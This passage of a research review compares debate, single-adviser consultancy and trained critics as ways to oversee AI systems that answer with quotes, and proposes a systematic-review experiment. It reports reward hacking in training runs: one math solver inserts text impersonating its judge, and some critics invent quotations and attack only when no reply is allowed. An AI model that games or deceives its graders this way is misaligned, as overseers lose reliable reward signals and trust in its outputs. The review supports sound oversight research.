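Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the adviser and four language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy in which the adviser was assigned an answer on every task. On the three tasks with a hidden article, most judges also did better with a debate than on their own, although the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did not. But every judge did best when it read the article itself. On tasks where nothing was hidden, debate offered little or no advantage over the judge answering alone.

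This suggests that showing the grader the retrieved pages would be an easier first step for quoting systems than adding an opponent. Current models can read far more text than GopherCite worked from. An opponent becomes useful when the material is too long for the grader or when the policy's search missed something.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Raters are more likely to have strong opinions about vaccines than about the characters in an unfamiliar science fiction story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested how much such opinions matter. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge 121 factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones.

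Each judge answered true or false, went through three rounds with either one GPT-4o consultant or two GPT-4o debaters, and then answered again. The advisers received reference sources to cite, and the judges could ask questions. As before, the consultant defended the wrong answer about half the time. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15 points higher with debate than with consultancy. Among sceptics, the difference was under 5 points and could be due to chance, partly because a single consultant also raised their accuracy, from 59.3% to 64.3%.

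The consultancy figures are more informative when split by who was right at the start.

| Consultant's answer | Judge's first answer | Judges right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 89.6% |
| Correct | Wrong | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 18.9% |
| Wrong | Correct | 49.3% |

The last row matters most for quoting systems, where a rater's own knowledge is the main protection against a selective quote. Judges who started with the right answer abandoned it about half the time after three rounds with a consultant who defended the wrong one. Those with mainstream views did so 60% of the time. Many of them may have been guessing at first, so switching isn't quite the same as giving up knowledge. Still, a rater's half-remembered facts seem to be a weak defence against a well-argued case with sources.

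An opponent made people with mainstream views much less likely to go from right to wrong, which happened in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Debaters also cited conflicting evidence more often. Two language models classified the arguments, and both labeled about 67% of debates as using this tactic, compared with 43% to 56% of consultancies. An opponent in a quoting system would ideally do the same, although the advisers here were given their sources and didn't have to search for them.

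When people with mainstream views were wrong both before and after the exchange, a consultant also raised their confidence more than a debate did, by 20 points on average compared with about 10. People who rate answers supported by quotes may therefore become more confident in their mistakes, which would matter if a developer gave more weight to confident ratings.

Rahman and colleagues ran the same comparison with language models as judges, and all of them did better with debate than with consultancy. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, did 19 points better. GPT-4o was right after 69.8% of debates, almost the same rate as the human judges. This rose to 78.5% when GPT-4o took on the background and beliefs of a particular human judge and the debaters knew what these were.

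Newer results for model judges are much less favourable. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, people and models judged pairs of statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology. One pair concerned whether US policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s restricted an existing market or merely explored the technology. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of each debate, in three turns of at most 100 words. Neither debater had a hidden text to quote from, so the experiment tests how judges respond to argument more than to evidence.

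The researchers balanced the human judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. The improvement within the debate group is statistically significant. The evidence that debate works better than a single adviser is weaker, because the debate group started ten points below the consultancy group and ended nine points above it. The percentages correspond to roughly 90 people in one group and 80 in the other, so a nine-point gap could easily be chance, though it is about the same size as the gap in the COVID-19 study.

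Majority votes did better than individual judges. The majority's accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and votes weighted by confidence reached 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after a debate did not improve accuracy. Confident verdicts were also more reliable. Keeping only those with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0%, but left little more than a quarter of the verdicts. A developer with plenty of raters could collect several independent verdicts per answer and discard those given with low confidence.

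Model judges started from a much stronger position. The table shows their accuracy when the researchers gave them no particular beliefs.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant. The paper's title is therefore too strong, since one model clearly improved and most of the others had little room to. When a judge already answers nine in ten questions correctly, a persuasive case for the wrong side can lower its accuracy more than a case for the right side can raise it. Gemma's result is harder to explain this way. Its accuracy fell to chance, which suggests that it couldn't distinguish sound arguments from unsound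 ones.

Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model that judged both debates and consultancies, so the finding that debate does no better than consultancy for models rests on it alone. Its accuracy fell after both. The researchers also instructed it to hold a true or a false general belief about each topic. With a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after a debate but rose from 11% to 21% after a consultancy. With a true belief, it rose from 91.4% to 93.4% after a debate but fell from 92% to 75% after a consultancy. It seems to have used the debate to find arguments for the belief it had been given. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given false beliefs in the same way, instead improved from 3.5% to 20.2% after debates.

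It is unclear why models gained from debate in the COVID-19 study but mostly did not here. One plausible reason is that the debaters in the earlier study had sources to cite, which gave the judge new information. If so, an opponent that brings counter-quotes would likely help more than one that only argues. In systems such as DR Tulu, where a language model does the grading, a developer who adds an opponent would have to test the particular grader first, because the same debate can help one model and mislead another.

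### Consultants who must defend the wrong answer

Nearly all of the comparisons above may overstate debate's advantage, because the researchers made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. If a quoting policy usually picks the right answer, its raters will be right far more often than the judges in these experiments were.

The COVID-19 results allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Combining the rows of the table above, judges accepted the consultant's answer 84% of the time when it was correct and 63% of the time when it was wrong. Now suppose that the consultant chooses its own answer, that it is right 90% of the time, and that judges respond as they did in the study. They would be right

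$$0.9 \times 0.84 + 0.1 \times 0.37 \approx 0.79$$

or about 79% of the time. That beats the 70% they achieved with debates, where free choice by one debater would change nothing as long as the other still had to defend the opposite answer. The single adviser comes out ahead whenever it is right more than about 70% of the time.

Kenton and colleagues found roughly this when they looked at advisers that choose their own side. They reused existing sessions, keeping only those in which the consultant had been assigned the answer it would have given unprompted. On the tasks with a hidden article, judges were right more often with such a consultant than with the matching form of debate. On the other tasks, judges were right about equally often with either.

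Of all the conditions in these experiments, this one is closest to quote-supported answering, because the adviser argues for its own answer and supports it with verified passages from a text the judge can't see. Judges accepted the adviser's answer about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent present, they rejected far more of the wrong answers, but also somewhat more of the right ones.

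For someone who just wants an answer, that may be a poor bargain. For training it looks better, because training depends on the difference in reward between right and wrong answers. Let $a$ be the chance that the judge accepts a correct answer and $b$ the chance that the judge accepts a wrong one. When half of the answers are wrong, the judge's accuracy is

$$\frac{a + (1-b)}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a - b = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$$

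The assigned-answer experiments therefore measure how much more often advisers persuade the judge when they argue for the truth than when they argue for a falsehood, even though they give a wrong estimate of how often a user would end up with the right answer. In the COVID-19 study, this advantage was about 20 percentage points for consultancy and 40 for debate. For the human advisers in the 2023 study, it was 48 points for consultancy and 68 for debate. For the language models that judged Khan and colleagues' exchanges, it was only 8 points for consultancy and 52 for debate.

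The objection is right that debate's higher accuracy doesn't show that people would get better answers from two advisers than from one honest one. But the higher accuracy does show that a policy would get more reward, on average, by telling the truth when somebody can reply. A falsehood may still be more convincing on some questions, and none of these studies reports how many.

Elasky and colleagues did not assign answers, and a critic still helped in three of their five model pairings, mainly by getting the judge to reject wrong answers.

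Judges may also be less guarded when they expect the adviser to be right than when they suspect that half of all consultants are lying. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told 192 people that a model was correct most of the time but not always, and gave them difficult questions on which the model, a version of GPT-4, was right 75% of the time. Half of the people read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. Reading these arguments didn't improve accuracy overall, but it did on the questions the model got wrong.

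In a second experiment, people read long answers from the same model and then researched them online. They became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. This suggests that giving raters a search engine would not replace an opponent. After reading a plausible answer, a person may well search for evidence that confirms it, whereas an opponent is rewarded for looking for evidence against it.

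Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had beaten both the model and people working alone. On questions of factual knowledge, people who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. The success could be partly due to people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. That strategy works only while people still know things the model doesn't, and a rater who follows it won't catch the model's mistakes on questions outside their knowledge.

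### How judges go wrong with both sides present

Even when an opponent presents the missing evidence, the judge may decide on other grounds. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how easily style alone changes a verdict. They had language models debate four detective stories with known solutions, with one side accusing the culprit and the other accusing an innocent suspect. Both sides could use only the same fixed set of facts from the story.

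The team then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. Some versions repeated early information to anchor the judge, some were longer, some used technical jargon, and some contained logical fallacies. The rewritten side was telling the truth in half of the manipulated debates. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate.

The rewriting moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 3 to 14 points. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, but each was based on too few people to be statistically significant by itself. Only 30% of participants could say afterwards which side had been manipulated. Those who could were less likely to have sided with it (48%, compared with 63% of those who couldn't).

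This is a weakness, since a policy under training would discover any style that wins. But the experiment shows less about debate than the paper's title suggests. The team rewrote one side's speeches and left the other's unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the fallacy or explain the jargon. The team also kept only the rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six language models, so the 8.6 points come from manipulations selected because they had worked. And without a single-adviser condition, nobody can tell whether the same tricks would have swayed a judge even more with only one adviser, though it would be surprising if they didn't.

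In the same study, judges identified the culprit 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The order was fixed within each story, with the truthful side first in two stories and second in the other two, so the gap may have arisen because one pair of stories was harder. If the gap were entirely due to order, it would be larger than most of the gains from debate in this section. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between debates in which both sides spoke at the same time and debates in which they took turns, though their judges were models.

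The written explanations from 242 participants were more hopeful. Participants who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on things like motive or opportunity. This is only a correlation, and some stories may have offered better physical evidence than others. But it fits with Parrish and colleagues' finding that quotes helped judges and arguments didn't. A developer could ask raters to name the passage that decided their verdict, which would at least make it harder for them to reward an answer for its style.

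In a small 2026 experiment, though, a single researcher gave judges a limited number of fact checks and found that they did worse with a few checks than with none. Two copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B debated questions about three invented worlds, with one copy defending the correct answer and the other a wrong one. Both debaters could read a page-long description of the world. The judge could not, but it could pick statements from the debate and have another model check whether the description supported them. The experiment covered 106 questions, with three debates on each. The table shows how often the dishonest side won.

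| Fact checks allowed | Judge: Llama 3.3 70B | Judge: Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not run |

The researcher read the debates in which checking had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one and found two main causes. One was mistakes by the checking model. For example, the judge asked whether the text said that a certain party had paid a fine without dispute. The text said that the party had paid but didn't mention any dispute, so the right answer was "not addressed". The checking model answered "no", which made an honest debater's sound point look like a lie. Errors of this kind caused about 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes.

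The other cause was that the judge would pick a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, learn that it was true, and conclude that the dishonest debater had the better case. This accounted for about 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes. Selective quotation can mislead a rater in the same way. The software confirms that the quoted words are in the source, and the rater counts this in the answer's favour, although it has no bearing on whether the answer is true.

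The dishonest side won none of the debates with twenty checks, but there were only 39 of them. If its true chance of winning had still been 1.9%, it would have lost all 39 almost half the time, so there is no real evidence that twenty checks are better than none. The larger judge was also right 98% of the time with no way to check anything, which suggests that the dishonest debater was easy to detect, perhaps because Llama argues badly for answers that the text contradicts. The judge might have needed the checks against a more skilful liar.

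The judge also chose what to check, and often chose badly. The honest debater had read the description and would usually have known which of its opponent's statements, or which missing fact, decided the question, but the experiment didn't let debaters direct the checks. A rival retriever would direct them by offering a counter-quote on the disputed point, so a judge with time for only one check could use it where the two sides disagree.

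## What training against an opponent changes

The accuracy figures for consultancy and debate come from judges reading exchanges by models whose training was finished. During training, a model produces more of whatever scored well, so a weakness that barely affects a judge's accuracy on fixed transcripts can come to determine most of the rewards.

A standard formula shows how large this effect can be. Suppose training maximises reward minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the original model $\pi_0$. The ideal result is

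$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Now suppose that one answer in a thousand contains a phrase that makes the judge accept the answer, whether or not it is true, and that the phrase raises the answer's reward from 0.7 to 1. On fixed transcripts, the phrase can change the judge's accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. But after training with $\beta = 0.03$, the policy uses the phrase in about 96% of its answers.

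A 2026 rerun of Irving and colleagues' pixel game shows this happening to selected evidence. One player named the class of an image and chose which 4 of its 36 squares a fixed judge would see. As the researchers moved this player from random choices to the best possible ones, its accuracy fell on all six sets of images, by 3 to 23 points. When a second player chose half of the squares to lower the first player's score, accuracy stayed within about four points of its starting level.

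The advantage disappeared when the researchers trained the judges too, using the squares that players chose. No version of debate then did meaningfully better than a single player. Retraining the judge may therefore be an alternative to adding an opponent, but it requires correct answers to train on, which raters can't supply if they can't detect omissions.

An opponent in training also searches for whatever wins, including its own tricks. Only training experiments can show whether its search or the policy's has more effect on the policy's answers.

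### Debaters that learn to quote more

The training experiment closest to quote-supported answering is still the one by Arnesen and colleagues. They first trained Llama3-8B, a small open model, to imitate transcripts of earlier debates, then trained it on debates against itself about stories the judge couldn't read. Software marked the genuine quotes. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts. The reward for each speech was the judge's expected final confidence in that speech's side. The researchers also trained a consultant in a similar way, but without an opponent.

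On 433 test questions, the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate as the debaters trained. Consultancy training produced no clear trend in accuracy, although the share of cases in which the judge sided with the consultant rose from 36% to about 50%.

After training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than before. The consultants quoted 70% fewer, though this figure is uncertain, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speech repeated their first. Debaters that did well with the training judge also did well with GPT-4o, which was not used in training (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation for consultants was only 0.51, so they had probably learned to exploit quirks of the training judge.

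Replies seem to have contributed little, since the judge was just as accurate after one-turn debates, where neither side could respond to the other. The experiment shows that competition can teach a model to present more evidence. But because the researchers assigned each debater its answer, the experiment can't show whether a model that chooses its own answer would learn to choose true ones.

### Mathematics with a fixed judge

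In their August 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues did let the policy choose. They trained the policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination and tested it on problems it hadn't trained on. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed throughout training. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the test problems, slightly more than the policy did at the start, but the policy was soon solving more.

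In the baseline, the judge read only the solution and decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, the judge also read a critique by the same policy in its other role. A third version checked the final answer against the known correct answer, to show roughly what a perfect judge would achieve.

| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reading the solution alone | 72.6% |
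| Judge reading the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Check against the known answer | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the first and last rows, or only two percentage points. The researchers consider what happened after accuracy peaked more important. In the baseline, reward kept rising while accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to whether the answer was right. With a critic, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there. On questions without known answers, developers couldn't tell when to stop training the baseline, so a method whose accuracy doesn't decline has value beyond the two-point gain.

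The baseline solver learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or a critic. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The solver trained with debate still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it did not learn to impersonate the judge or a critic.

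One possible confound is that the solver received weaker updates in the debate runs. To keep the two roles stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter in those runs, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A solver that learns more slowly will probably also learn to fool the judge more slowly. The long plateau is some evidence against this explanation, because a solver that was only learning more slowly should still have declined after its peak, but a baseline with equally weak updates would settle the question. The comparison also uses three baseline runs and four debate runs, and the statistics treat several attempts at the same problem as independent.

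In a preliminary run, they also tested a judge that saw two solutions to the same problem and rewarded the better one. The policy learned to exploit this judge faster than in the baseline. This bears on the objection that GopherCite and WebGPT already had competition because raters compared two answers. In this run, seeing a rival answer did not replace having someone point out what was wrong with the first.

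Instructions didn't protect the judge either. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, training overrode this and accuracy reached a similar peak. Telling critics to be honest had just as little lasting effect. A model trained to quote evidence and told to represent it fairly would probably stop doing so if one-sided answers received more reward.

Persuasion also seems to carry over to new questions more easily than mathematical skill does. The difference in reward between training problems and new ones was much smaller when the reward came from a judge than when it came from checking the answer. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes similar errors on many questions, whereas each problem requires its own mathematics. If raters favor good news, a policy could learn to exploit this on a few topics and then do so on all of them.

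### Critics that learn to bluff

The critic in the main experiment learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped, but also to quibble over the wording of problems. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it.

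When the solver could reply, accuracy under the weakened judge rose to nearly that of the ordinary debate under the normal judge, although the replies relied on capital letters and accusations. In a quoting system, software could block the invented quotations before the judge saw them.

Kenton and colleagues compare their work with a concurrent project by Wells and three co-authors, in which critics bluffed in the main runs. Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B as both solver and critic on the harder problems in MATH, a dataset of competition questions, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The solver's accuracy rose in every run. With a critic, it ended between the levels reached with the judge alone and with an answer check. But the critic learned to condemn solutions harshly whether they were right or wrong. In a longer version, it first agreed with the solution and then attacked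 it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer respond. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

The solver probably kept improving because training compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above average. Suppose a critic's attacks cut the judge's acceptance of correct solutions from 90% to 30% and of incorrect ones from 65% to 5%. The gap is 25 percentage points both before and after, so the solver has the same incentive to be right. It loses that incentive only if the attacks make the judge reject correct and incorrect solutions equally often.

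The two projects therefore disagree more about judges than about solvers. Kenton and colleagues think the results differ mainly because MATH was too easy for the Qwen model, which had largely mastered it before training. When most solutions are right, a critic rewarded only for rejections has few real faults to report and a strong incentive to invent them. The Wells team also limited each turn to 768 tokens, which kept the solver from performing at its best. The gap between policy and judge was wider in the Wells project too, and Kenton and colleagues saw similar bluffing once they weakened their own judge. Their word limit removed one way of overwhelming the judge. The Wells results come from a single run of each version, so chance may explain some of the difference.

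With a judge as capable as the debaters, the Wells runs no longer differed clearly in accuracy, and false rejections rose more slowly. So a critic is most useful when the judge is weak, which is also when the critic can most easily deceive it.

A critic with good judgment doesn't solve this. Kenton and colleagues trained one critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, using known answers, and it did reasonably well. They rewarded another for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. Debate favours the truth only if the judge can recognise a sound refutation, and that seems to have been the hard part here.

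### Whether the critic has to learn

A prompted critic that never changes would take less compute than a trained one and could not learn tricks. Elasky and colleagues tested such critics in May 2026, without training any policy. They measured how well a weak judge could label a stronger model's answers as right or wrong, since those labels would become the policy's reward. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

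The judge read the answer alone, the answer and its author's defence (consultancy), or the answer, the defence and a critic's contribution. The score ranges from 0 to 100 and averages how well the judge identified right answers and how well it identified wrong ones.

| Task | Answering model and critic | Judge | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 |
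| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt. The three large gains came in the pairings where the critic classified answers better than the judge could alone. In those pairings, a judge who read the critique scored within three points of the critic. On programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not produce the same benefit.

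In the three successful pairings, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often than under consultancy, and rejected right ones about as often as before. Accepting fewer wrong answers helps training more than rejecting fewer right ones would, because a policy repeats the mistakes that earn reward. But Elasky and colleagues warn that better labels don't guarantee a better policy. Their labels apply to the first step of training, before the policy could adapt to the critic.

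The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated later training steps without changing any model. For each of 28 questions, it generated 50 solutions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model acted as judge and scored every combination of solution and critique. The group then calculated which solutions a policy would choose if it picked the best of several by that score. On programming questions, selecting more strongly by the judge's score without a critic raised the score but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. Also selecting the strongest critiques made no measurable difference, though the sample was too small to detect a modest one.

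Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from preliminary runs, in which critics that didn't learn did no better than the baseline and sometimes worse. The two results are compatible because choosing among 50 existing solutions can't produce a trick that none of them contains, while a policy trained for many steps can gradually find whatever such a critic misses.

*RLAC* (2025) shows what a policy may learn from a fixed critic. The policy wrote short biographies, and the critic flagged one statement in each as false. A program checked the statement against Wikipedia and rewarded the critic if it was false or the policy if it was true, so the critic's reward didn't depend on persuading a judge. The table shows the average number of facts in an eight-sentence biography by the small model Qwen3-4B.

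| Version | Correct facts | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 12.1 |
| Trained against a fixed critic | 17.8 | 3.8 |
| Trained against a learning critic | 21.6 | 4.8 |

The policy avoided errors partly by stating less when it trained against the fixed critic. When the critic was also learning, the policy made far fewer errors and included more correct facts than before. The share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9% with the larger Qwen3-8B. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed almost six times as many checks.

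The gains depended entirely on the checker. When the researchers replaced its verdicts with random ones, the biographies became slightly less accurate than before training. The method also penalises only false statements, so a biography that praised a politician's reforms but omitted a fraud conviction would receive no penalty.

### How close these tasks come to quoted answers

In *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?*, Kim (2026) studied a setup closer to a contest over evidence. A model drafted legal arguments, a copy of it attacked them, and software checked both sides' citations. The model earned extra reward if its argument survived the attack. Kim compared this model with one trained similarly but without the opponent.

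Training against an opponent brought no reliable benefit. An independent judge model preferred the opponent-trained model's arguments 28 times and the other model's 29 times, with 9 ties. A follow-up with a stronger opponent ended in a tie, 32 to 32. An early test on 18 cases had suggested a 29% advantage, but it disappeared when Kim added 11 more cases.

This is weak evidence that opponents don't help, because the samples were small and the reward was flawed. The survival reward measured how much each side's citations overlapped with the authorities in a reference answer. Kim found that the opponent's reply had almost no effect on the reward, because a good opposing lawyer cites different authorities. In effect, the model was rewarded for matching the reference list. The same mistake would be easy to make with quotes, because a strong counter-quote usually comes from a document that isn't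 mentioned in the first answer.

| Training study | Evidence the models could quote | How the researchers knew what was right |
|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | One short story | Multiple-choice answer key |
| Kenton and colleagues | None | Known final answers |
| Wells project | None | Known final answers |
| *RLAC* | None | Wikipedia, and tests for its programming tasks |
| Kim | Legal authorities | Reference list of authorities |

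No policy in these studies searched a large corpus, chose its own answer to an open question and supported it with quotes while an opponent looked for passages against it. The studies all needed a way to check the results, so they used tasks whose answers were already known. The rewards also all came from automatic judges or checkers. Human judges may well respond differently, since *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that the same debates affected human and model judges in different ways.

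A judge can in principle find a mathematical error by working through the solution, but cannot discover a study that a quoted answer left out just by thinking about the answer. An opponent could therefore be more useful for quoted answers than it was in mathematics.

Spurious objections could also be harder to stop than in the mathematics experiments, where critics had to invent errors in correct solutions. On a disputed medical question, a critic can nearly always find a real passage that seems to contradict the right answer. A policy might respond by writing answers too vague to attack, much as the policy in *RLAC* wrote less when it faced a fixed critic.

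### An experiment that would test the argument directly

Systematic reviews would be a good source of questions. Each one provides a full record of the studies on a medical question and a conclusion that can serve as a reasonable answer key. The researchers would put the studies, but not the reviews, in a searchable corpus, and would take questions only from reviews published after the models' training data ends. The policy would search this corpus, give an answer and support it with at most three quotes. A weaker, fixed judge would see only what the models show it.

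Before training, the researchers would construct the most convincing three-quote case they can for each possible answer and have the judge rate it. On some questions, the judge will rate the case for the false answer higher. The clearest prediction from the argument about one-sided training is that, without an opponent, the policy will learn to give the false answer on these questions. On the remaining questions, an opponent should make much less difference.

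The same starting policy would then go through training under six conditions.

1. The judge sees the answer and its quotes.
2. The judge also sees every page the policy opened.
3. A critic that can't search comments on the answer.
4. A rival retriever that doesn't learn searches for counter-quotes.
5. A rival retriever learns alongside the policy.
6. The policy earns reward for matching the review's conclusion.

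The second condition would show whether developers could get the same benefit without an opponent. Another control could add random passages on the same topic, to test whether the judge does better just because it has more text. The learning rate and the number of updates to the answering role would have to be the same in every condition, unlike in the debate runs on mathematics. In the conditions with an opponent, the policy would get one reply, and its reward would be the judge's belief in the answer after the whole exchange. That avoids Kim's problem, because a counter-quote from an unexpected document can change the reward.

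After training, the policy would answer new questions with no opponent present, as it would for a user. The main result would be its accuracy on the questions where a convincing case can be made for a false answer. The researchers would also count the contrary studies that the policy opened but didn't mention, and check whether it had begun to search more narrowly, refuse more questions or give vaguer answers. Human raters could judge a sample to see whether the trained policies mislead people and not just the model judge.

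The experiment would need to be fairly large. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75% with 80% power takes about 1,250 test questions per condition if each condition uses different questions, and detecting a two-point difference like the one in mathematics takes about 7,500. Using the same questions in every condition would reduce these numbers, but each condition would still need several training runs, because two runs with the same settings can produce different results. Xiao and colleagues' audit of search agents used 200 questions from systematic reviews, so a full test would need a much larger collection.

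The argument for an opponent would have direct support if the policy in the first condition learned to give false answers when they could be defended more convincingly than the true ones, and the policy in the fifth condition did not. If the first policy stayed accurate and kept mentioning contrary studies, one-sided training would have created an incentive that the policy didn't act on, and an opponent would have little to correct.
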